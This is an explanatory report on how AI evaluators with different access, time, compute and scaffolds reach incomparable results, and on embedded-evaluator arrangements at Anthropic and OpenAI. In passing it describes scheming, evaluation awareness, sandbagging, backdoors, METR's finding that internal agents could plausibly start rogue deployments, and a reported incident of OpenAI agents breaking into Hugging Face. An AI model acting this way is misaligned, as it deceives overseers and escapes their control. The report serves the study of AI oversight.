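# Comparing AI evaluators who have different access to the model

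## Who evaluates AI models, and why can their results not be compared directly?

An AI evaluation is a structured test in which an evaluator gives a model tasks or questions, scores its answers, and concludes what the model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. The companies that build the most capable models evaluate them, and so do government institutes and independent organisations. These groups work under very different access conditions, meaning the limits on what they can see or change in the model, what the company tells them, how much time and computing power they have, and what they may publish.

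Take an invented case. Two teams run the same 50 hacking tasks on what both describe as the same model. Team A reports that the model solved 40% of them, Team B 60%. Luck could account for some of this, since models answer partly at random. With one attempt at each task, the typical random error in the difference between two such scores is at most about ten percentage points, so a gap of twenty is probably not luck alone. That leaves at least eight other explanations:

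- The teams tested different snapshots. A snapshot is the exact version of a model at one moment, and developers often go on changing a model until they release it.
- Team A tested the model with its safeguards on, so some of its failures were refusals to do tasks the model could have done.
- Team B paid for a larger token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write during one attempt at a task. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) A model that runs out of tokens halfway fails the task.
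- Team B used a better scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.
- Team B had four weeks and Team A four days, which left Team A no time to repair tasks that had failed for technical reasons.
- The teams scored differently, and Team B gave credit for solutions that Team A counted as incomplete.
- Team B had more skill at getting models to perform.
- One of the teams had a stake in the answer. A developer may prefer a low score on a dangerous ability, and so may an outside group that needs the developer's goodwill for its next test.

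These explanations overlap. A better scaffold can come from skill, extra weeks, or details the developer shared with only one team, and a reader can't tell which from the two percentages alone.

### The three groups

Company teams test their own models to decide what to do with them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models, describes a two-stage process. The team first checks whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, such as being able to give substantial help with making biological weapons. If it has, the company adds protections and the team tests whether they work well enough. These teams know the model better than any outsider does, and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concedes that developers have more context on their own training runs than third parties could feasibly build up. But the teams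 also have a conflict of interest, because their employer wants to sell the model.

Government institutes evaluate AI models to inform the state about coming developments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its early account of its methods, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, gives two reasons for state testing: officials need to prepare for new risks, and state evaluators can draw on national security information that others lack. The institute thought the science was too new for an evaluation to certify any model as safe.

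Its American counterpart was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the government renamed it in the second half of 2026. It shows that a government evaluator can have both a political stake and a small budget. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of foreign models. It also includes guarding American firms against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, which measurement alone would not require. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. It also reported that the center has no permanent leader and recently began to report informally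 to the White House. The story overstates its claim that the center has stopped publishing its research, since NIST's list of publications includes an item on a Chinese model from August 2026 and a draft guideline open for comment until February 2027.

Some evaluators are independent of both companies and governments. METR, which assesses the risks of frontier models, relies on donations, though OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have given it model access and free tokens. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argues that an outside body can build up that expertise once and apply it across many developers. The weakness of independent organisations is that they depend on developers for access. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says that because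 companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

Some evaluators now want to work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside staff should have access like an employee's because testing the finished model comes too late for harms that arise during development. OpenAI has started a pilot of this kind, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found it much more restrictive than the "employee level" access the company's chief executive had promised.

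Outside evaluators also do different jobs for developers, which affects how closely their results should match the company's. The Frontier Model Forum lists three. First, an assessor may confirm the company's work, for example by rerunning the same tests. This may require a near-identical model version, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which the Forum acknowledges are often hard to obtain. Second, an assessor may test the company's conclusion using its own methods, so a different result would not be surprising. Third, it may supply expertise or staff that the company is short of. The Forum adds that the field has no technical standards for such tests, so assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare even when they intend to measure the same thing.

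### What an evaluation measures

Evaluations fall into three broad kinds. A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try to elicit its best performance, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a program. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it breaks into a computer that nobody told it to enter. A safeguards test measures how well refusals, filters and monitoring hold up against a user who wants harmful help.

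Each kind of test needs different access. Safeguards interfere with a capability test, because a refusal and an inability get the same score. A safeguards test needs them on, set up as they will be for customers. Propensity tests are complicated by what Apollo and others call evaluation awareness, where the model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of both evaluation awareness and deception could look harmless in the test and behave differently afterwards. A related worry in capability tests is sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability. If Team A in the invented case left the safeguards on and Team B removed them, both percentages could be right, because Team A measured something close to the product and Team B measured something close to the model's underlying ability.

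Methods also vary within each kind. The AI Security Institute uses automatically graded question sets, tasks in which a model must find a "flag" hidden on a target computer, long sessions in which experts probe the model by hand (red-teaming), and studies of whether people do better at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. It cautions against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

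### The vocabulary of access

A model consists of its weights, billions of numbers set during training that turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run, inspect and alter the model freely. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and give others access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to the model and get text back.

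With black-box access, an evaluator sees only the model's outputs. These may include the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which can help to show whether the model refused a task or was unable to do it. Grey-box access lets the evaluator see or change some internals. For example, the evaluator might see the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model, including its activations (the intermediate values it computes as it processes a text), its gradients (how its error would change with a small change in each weight), and custom training of any kind. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) explains that black-box tests can establish that a model behaves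 in some way, and that looking inside can help explain why.

A helpful-only model is a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It matters most for elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. The AI Security Institute's elicitation methods include better prompts, different sampling settings, fine-tuning, breaking safeguards and scaffolding. The institute said it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much from a model as a determined user could. Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if an evaluator tunes its prompts on the same tasks it uses for scoring, so the institute uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

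### A taxonomy of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, group an outside evaluator's conditions into three categories: model access, model information and time frame. They use these categories to define three access levels. Model information covers non-public facts about the model's training data, the set-up in which it will run, the company's own test results, and safeguards. They were responding to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks for "appropriate" access without defining it.

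| | AL1 | AL2 (AL1, plus) | AL3 (AL2, plus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: outputs, chain of thought, helpful-only model, versions from during training, safety filters on or off | Grey-box: fine-tuning on own data, token probabilities, sampling controls, filter responses | White-box: activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines, full access to filters |
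| Model information | Outline of training topics, standing instructions and tools, statements about internal tests, safeguards and their performance | Tool and sampling settings, detailed description of internal test methods | Detailed contents of training data, scaffold design, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time frame | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

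Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. They consider AL2 feasible for companies today.

The table puts the helpful-only model in the lowest level because an evaluator can query it without seeing any internals. Black-box evaluators may therefore face different safeguards. One may have a version that never refuses, while another has only the public product, whose guardrails can hide the model's real ability. The levels also differ little in time frame. AL1 already requires 20 business days, the period the European code treats as appropriate for most evaluations, yet outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A real evaluation can combine AL2 access to the model with less time than AL1 requires, and the paper expects companies to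 mix levels. A report is therefore more useful if it gives the conditions under each heading than if it gives only a level.

More of one kind of access does not make up for the lack of another. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. An evaluator with black-box access will have great trouble finding it, even with the complete training data, because there are too many possible inputs to try. An evaluator with white-box access has a better chance. Extra access also takes time to use, so a large set of internal reports is of little use to a team with a close deadline.

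According to the paper, greater access can partly make up for limited time. If a model gives the right short answer to a question half the time, a black-box evaluator who asks 100 times will typically misestimate that rate by five percentage points, and must ask 400 times to halve the error. An evaluator with token probabilities can often read the rate directly. That saves days of sampling, but it doesn't replace the days an evaluator needs to write a better test.

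### What the levels leave out

None of the three levels sets a computing budget, and too small a budget can keep an evaluator from using the access an agreement grants. Testers told Axios that they often share a single API connection with other testers and quickly hit its usage caps. For example, an evaluator that wanted to make ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, with two million tokens per attempt, would need a billion tokens. Under a cap of 100 million tokens a day, the run would take ten days, or half of a 20-day testing window, not counting any reruns after bug fixes.

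Staff effort is also missing. Charnock and colleagues assume the same staffing whatever the time frame, so longer access means more expert hours. That is reasonable for comparing time frames, but staffing differs between organisations. Two people working for 20 days put in 40 working days, while ten people working for five days put in 50. Effort also affects which tests are possible. In the AI Security Institute's early plan, light automated tests took a few days, tests with manual elicitation took one to two weeks, and full expert red-teaming took several weeks. A team with little time or few people will mostly run light automated tests.

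### Two meanings of a fair comparison

A reader comparing Team A and Team B may want to know which is the better evaluator. That requires either equal access or a way to estimate what each team would have found with equal access. Only then can the reader split the 20-point gap into an access effect, which would vanish if the teams had equal access, and a skill effect, which would vanish if they were equally skilled. Team A may well be the stronger team, since getting 40% in four days from a model that kept refusing could be harder than what Team B did.

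The person may instead want to know what the two reports together show about the model. That requires knowing the conditions each team worked under, but the conditions do not have to be equal. If Team B had a helpful-only model, four weeks and sound scoring, its result shows that the model can solve about 30 of the 50 tasks with that much access and time, and Team A's lower score does not contradict this. Averaging the two scores to 50% would describe neither team's situation. Team A's score may be the better guide to how much an ordinary customer could get out of the product in a few days.

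The aims of comparing evaluators fairly and learning about the model can conflict. Limiting every evaluator to a chat window for a week would make the comparison fair, but everyone would learn less about the model.

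## What access do outside evaluators get, and on what terms?

A company's own evaluators have the widest access to a model. They have the weights and can fine-tune the model, switch off its safeguards, read its raw chain of thought and test checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) before training ends. They also work alongside the people who built it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a list of resources that OpenAI's researchers use. It includes the source code, saved checkpoints, the data for training and testing, technical documents and monitoring systems, and the researchers can also talk to the engineers who did the work. An employee who gets an odd result can search the training data for a cause and ask the engineer who chose that data, while an outsider with only the finished model has to guess at the cause.

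Outside evaluators have usually started much later. Until recently, according to Apollo Research, they often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Their testing time has ranged from none before release to more than 20 business days. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week in 2025, near the short end of that range. In 2026 a few independent groups began working much more closely with the companies, while governments began to dispute which state should test first.

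### What governments can ask for

In the United States, government testing depends on the companies' consent. In August 2026 the White House added a voluntary framework for one type of test, after an executive order of 2 June had set the deadline for it. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), before advanced American models are released, testers are to measure their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

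When testing is voluntary, it is hard to know why the government has published no result for a model. The company may have declined the test, the testers may have run out of time, or they may have kept the result secret. Working for the government also doesn't guarantee deep access. *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists the US government's CAISI with Apollo Research and METR as evaluators that lack the time and model access for rigorous testing.

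The UK AI Security Institute has typically tested models before their release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing a *Politico* story, reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, launched on 22 September. A senior American official told *Politico* that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. The story relies on unnamed sources, and neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly wrote. Kelly counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

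The request concerned the order of testing, so it did not permanently bar the British institute from these models. Once a model is on sale, the institute can use the public version, with its safeguards on, like any other customer. But if it has to wait until then, it can't report problems in time for the company to fix them before launch. Going second may also mean testing a later snapshot than the Americans did.

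In its early plans, the AI Security Institute proposed testing a model whenever it passes the previous best on general benchmarks, including during training. It also wanted tests when a company adds tools or a fine-tuning service to a released model, and when advances elsewhere let users get more out of the model. Evaluators who get access only once, before release, cannot test the effects of these later changes.

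The European Union's voluntary code of practice sets loose written terms for outside evaluators. It is more specific about time (20 business days) than about what counts as "appropriate" access. A company could offer a month of either chat access or fine-tuning access and argue that it had complied.

The AI Act, the law behind the code, gives the European Commission a stronger power. When the Commission evaluates a general-purpose model, it can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. Other evaluators gain no right of access from this power and still have to negotiate with the company.

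### METR's pilot with four companies

METR negotiated unusually broad access in early 2026 for a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. They also gave it non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

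The pilot assessed companies rather than individual models, and METR did not tie it to any release. This removes the pressure of outside testing just before a launch, when every extra day either delays the product or comes too late to affect it. A periodic assessment can also cover models that the company never sells.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, though some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and after they commented, METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

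METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

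A company's ability to withdraw without public notice is the more serious weakness for a reader. Four companies appear in the report, but outsiders cannot tell whether others started the process and left. A company that withdrew because of a bad result would look the same as one that had never joined. The option could also have influenced the report even if no company used it, because METR knew throughout that a company could leave and withdraw its information.

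METR says that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions during it. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is of little use for ranking them.

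METR stands by its conclusions despite these pressures. Because the pressures push towards a milder report, they give readers more reason to doubt its reassuring statements than its alarming ones. An evaluator that wants to keep the goodwill of four companies has more reason to double-check a claim that their internal agents could plausibly go rogue than a claim that a rogue deployment would not be highly robust.

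### The case for working inside a company

Embedded evaluators work inside the company. Apollo Research argues for this partly because a misaligned model in internal use might start a rogue deployment or try to corrupt its successor long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. An outside team that can only test the model can't observe these procedures.

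Apollo's main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose well before the final checkpoint existed, so no test of that checkpoint could have caught it.

The example proves that late testing is insufficient, but an embedded evaluator might not have prevented the break-in either, since OpenAI's own staff had employee access and did not prevent it. Outsiders with the same access add something only if they look for problems the staff overlook or can tell the public things the staff can't.

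Company leaders quickly backed the idea. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. Companies also promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators under an agreement with the US government, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

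### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. METR had already carried out a separate exercise inside Anthropic earlier that year. Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Its stated aim was for evaluators to understand a frontier company's systems as well as the company does.

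*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. This makes "employee-like" more specific, because what employees can see depends on their jobs. A risk team's access is valuable, but it may not include everything that the people who train the models can see.

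Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, based on the company's announcement). METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. Anthropic decides whether information falls into one of the categories, so if METR disagrees, it can complain publicly but the information stays hidden.

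### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower arrangements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a different job:

- Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors.
- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
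- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), is analysing model internals to help monitor and debug training.

METR has deep access to a small part of the company. It can set its own priorities within the one run, and the terms Mowshowitz quotes let it sample the relevant checkpoints, read transcripts from training and testing, and see the records of monitoring for misalignment.

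Apollo has complained about a similar limit. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, says in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." Apollo considers the terms too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, and researchers at another organisation, Nightingale, warn that the assessment may not reach a definitive result.

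The complaint has force because of the claims Apollo is to assess, including that training did not incentivise subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. A single clear counterexample would refute either claim, even if it came from a small part of the evidence. Confirming either claim takes much broader access, since the problem could lie in a stage of training that Apollo never saw. With narrow access, a finding of subversion would therefore be informative, but a report that Apollo found none would apply only to the part it examined.

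*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models and their raw chains of thought. At least one of the models is internal-only. Staff may also read selected internal tests, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. They can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what it got, and how refusals affected its conclusions. It says that the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

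Two of OpenAI's publication rules could keep the public from learning what embedding is most likely to reveal. The first bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, even though Apollo's case for embedding rests partly on the danger from models in internal use. For those results, the public will have to rely on a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which is to receive the complete findings. The second rule bars Apollo from publishing information it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restricts the use of engineers' frank remarks, which may be the best reason for working on site. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

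Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, welcomes the four partners as credible and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but he concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as honouring the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. The pilot may still be a first step, since OpenAI and Transluce intend a follow-up with broader and deeper access in early 2027.

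### The arrangements side by side

An empty cell in this table does not mean that a company refused the access.

| Evaluator and date | Models and snapshots | Chain of thought, fine-tuning, weights | Non-public information | Time | Publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | Any snapshot, safeguards on or off | All three | As much as the employee's role allows | From early training onwards | Company decides | |
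| Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Version before release | | | About a week | | Charnock and colleagues |
| METR at four companies, February to March 2026 | Most capable internal models | Raw chain of thought | Capabilities, internal use, monitoring, pace of progress | Four-week assessment window | No company approval of the public report; redactions and silent exit allowed | METR |
| US government framework, August 2026 | Advanced American models, for cyber tests, if the company agrees | | | Before release | | Stanciuc |
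| UK AI Security Institute, September 2026 | New OpenAI and Anthropic models only after US tests, at the White House's request | | | | | Kelly |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | | | Internal tools much like those of the company's risk teams | | No veto; redactions in set categories | EconoTimes |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | | Training data, test results, monitoring records | Four months | Redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Mowshowitz |
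| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | A handful, at least one internal-only | Raw chain of thought | Selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Transluce |

The independent groups have gained more information about the model than control over it. In their announcements, Transluce and METR both mention raw chains of thought, but neither mentions fine-tuning, weights or a version without safeguards. This suggests that Transluce has model access no deeper than AL1, along with some of the internal material that belongs to AL3. It can read how OpenAI tested a model but may be unable to retrain the model to see whether those tests missed something.

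Unlike the other evaluators, Goodfire gets access to model internals, which its work requires. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns, so it has the weakest duty to inform the public. Mowshowitz compares this arrangement to contract work.

### What readers lose

Evaluators with closer access see more evidence, but they can often share less of it with readers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examines how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not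 discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their content.

METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to put it together. The redactions therefore matter more than they would if the evidence pointed clearly one way, in which case a reader would lose little by taking a competent evaluator's word for it. Conclusions from ambiguous evidence depend on judgement, and a reader who can't see the evidence can't tell how another expert would have judged it.

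An earlier case illustrates how much a public document can differ from its private version. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two.

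Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on private judgement at this stage of the science. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Companies also don't usually make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly verify. Cotra therefore considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature, because the field can't develop safety standards while the evidence stays hidden.

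Anthropic replies, in effect, that it was never going to publish everything, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its substitute is to give a few evaluators deep access and have them publish reasoned conclusions. This is better than a company's unsupported word, but it has the defect that Cotra describes when compared with open evidence. An auditor's opinion carries weight in accounting partly because everyone knows the rules that the auditor applied, and evaluators of loss-of-control risk don't yet have such rules.

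### Security on both sides

Companies also worry that outsiders will leak their secrets or have them stolen. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that outside evaluations must go beyond black-box tests. They treat secure remote access as a condition for this, and discuss technical safeguards for both the evaluator and the company. The companies' concern is reasonable, because stolen weights would be worth far more to a thief than a password to a chat interface.

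METR's own experience shows that evaluators are targets. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole an API key for public models in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its public systems and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident, but it calls both near-misses and has since spent more on security. The loss would have been more serious if the stolen key had given access to an unreleased model.

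Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators, like developers, have information to protect, because held-out tests rely on questions that developers and the public haven't seen. If a developer sees the questions, it can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score then no longer measures ability. Bucknall and colleagues call the problem of protecting both sides "mutual privacy".

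Working on site protects the company's confidential material more easily than the evaluator's. Anthropic and OpenAI both give embedded staff company devices and workspace, so less of the company's sensitive material has to leave its offices. But an evaluator who runs a held-out test on the company's machines must trust the company not to look at it. Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests at OpenAI, but it takes a greater risk if it brings in more of its best ones.

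### How independent are the evaluators?

The sharpest criticism of embedding concerns METR's role at Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but Gyges counts its free tokens as payment because the companies sell tokens. Gyges also suspects that some of METR's grant money comes indirectly from investors in Anthropic, but admits to having no proof of the last link in that chain.

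Another objection is that METR is too small. It has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so Gyges thinks METR could not even record what Anthropic is doing. Six people can still investigate a few well-chosen questions in depth, as financial auditors do when they check a sample of transactions. But they can't watch a whole company, so a null result from them should carry less weight the more of the company it is meant to cover.

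Gyges's strongest point is that outside evaluators can stay only as long as the company allows, which is true regardless of anyone's friendships or funding. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to resident examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But those examiners have legal authority, and a bank cannot remove them. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could protest in public but could not insist on staying. Transluce is also at OpenAI by invitation, and OpenAI approves the individual Transluce employees who may come in and decides on each request for further access.

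Defenders of embedding can point to rules against the more obvious conflicts of interest. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosure and cooling-off periods. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can also take disputes to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. These rules can't remove every conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned the offer down.

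METR's conduct also shows that it is willing to embarrass its host on some points. It told the public that Anthropic had redacted most of its best material. According to Brinsa, it also suggested that Anthropic should have described its speed-up as roughly two instead of less than two. But METR admits that it left some unflattering claims out of its report on the four companies, and readers can't tell how often it withholds such criticism.

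Even complete independence would not be enough. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer, an approach borrowed from auditing in other high-stakes industries. A precise claim would make it harder for a company to quietly restrict access, because everyone could see what evidence the claim requires.

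Governments could make evaluators' funding and access more secure in ways that companies can't. Public money would reduce evaluators' dependence on free tokens and on donors with ties to the industry, and a legal right of access would stop a company from ending an inconvenient assessment. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has set a target date of 15 December 2026 for proposing how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators. But governments also have their own interests, and in September the White House asked for new models to be kept from the British testers.

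## How much do time, computing budget and elicitation effort change a result?

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the evaluator gave it poor instructions, few tools or too small a token budget. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator gets and the score the model could reach with better elicitation, and it can be large. In 2025 Pimpale and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The model solved 33% of them with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation, as cited in Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026).

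A capability score is usually a lower bound on what a model can do. A success proves that the model can do a task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, since the same model might have succeeded if another evaluator had given it more tokens or a better scaffold.

### How elicitation raises a score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can find a flag, a secret piece of text, hidden on a web server. The evaluator can raise the chance of success in several steps:

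1. Improve the prompt. Given a bare instruction, the model may only describe an attack in general terms. A better prompt states the goal, the rules and the form of the answer.
2. Add tools. With a command line, the model can scan the server and run an attack.
3. Build a scaffold. The scaffold returns the result of each command to the model and asks for the next step. It may also make the model write a plan or check its work.
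4. Allow a longer attempt. The model then has room to abandon a failed approach and try another. Because a model can read only so much text at once, long attempts also need compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary.
5. Accept more than one answer, so that a wrong flag doesn't end the attempt.
6. Give feedback. If the model learns that its flag was wrong, it has a reason to keep looking.

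Some evaluators also fine-tune the model, which requires deeper access. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) note in *Frontier Lag* that even sampling settings, such as how much randomness the model uses in choosing words, can change the ranking of the best models.

How much time, computing and elicitation effort an evaluator should put into a test depends on the question. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's average performance from the best it can do with enough resources. For dangerous abilities, the best performance matters more, but the resources used in testing still need a limit. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), bases that limit on the resources of the people who might misuse the model. By that standard, a test meant to cover a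 state's hackers needs far more elicitation than one for a lone amateur.

### How much the scaffold matters

Starace measured how the scaffold affects performance on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Five models answered 139 questions from GAIA's two easier levels, making three attempts at each question in each of three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and acting in a single loop. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, it cycles through planning, acting and checking the result. In the planner-executor scaffold, it writes a complete plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh start.

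These are the shares of correct answers on the harder of the two levels:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |

Opus has the widest spread, at 28 percentage points. A different model led under each scaffold, but the leading models' margins of error overlap, so the table doesn't establish which model is best under any scaffold. There is stronger evidence that Opus's position relative to GPT-5.5 changed. Opus was 21 points behind under ReAct, well outside the margins of error, and about level under the other two scaffolds.

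Two problems make the 28 points less certain. First, the table leaves out attempts spoiled by a software fault, which affected only the Claude models in the two scaffolds with a planning step. If those attempts count as failures, the spread for Opus falls to 14 points, and GPT-5.5 beats it under all three scaffolds. Second, the ReAct scaffold had a web browser where the others had a search tool, and it had no text editor, so some of its deficit may come from the tools.

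The other two scaffolds had identical tools, so they give a cleaner comparison. Moving from planner-actor-rater to planner-executor raised Gemini's score by 11 points and cut Haiku's by 26. The best scaffold therefore differs between models, so two teams can't make their results comparable just by agreeing to use the best one.

Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold. The Claude models did so on the easier questions, where the spread fell from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus, again leaving out the spoiled attempts. On the harder questions, all three had spreads of more than 20 points. Starace also cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks. It found that the order of the models stayed stable, though their scores under a new scaffold were hard to predict. Scaffolds thus seem to change scores more reliably than rankings. In the invented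 case of Team A and Team B, a difference in scaffold alone could explain the 20-point gap.

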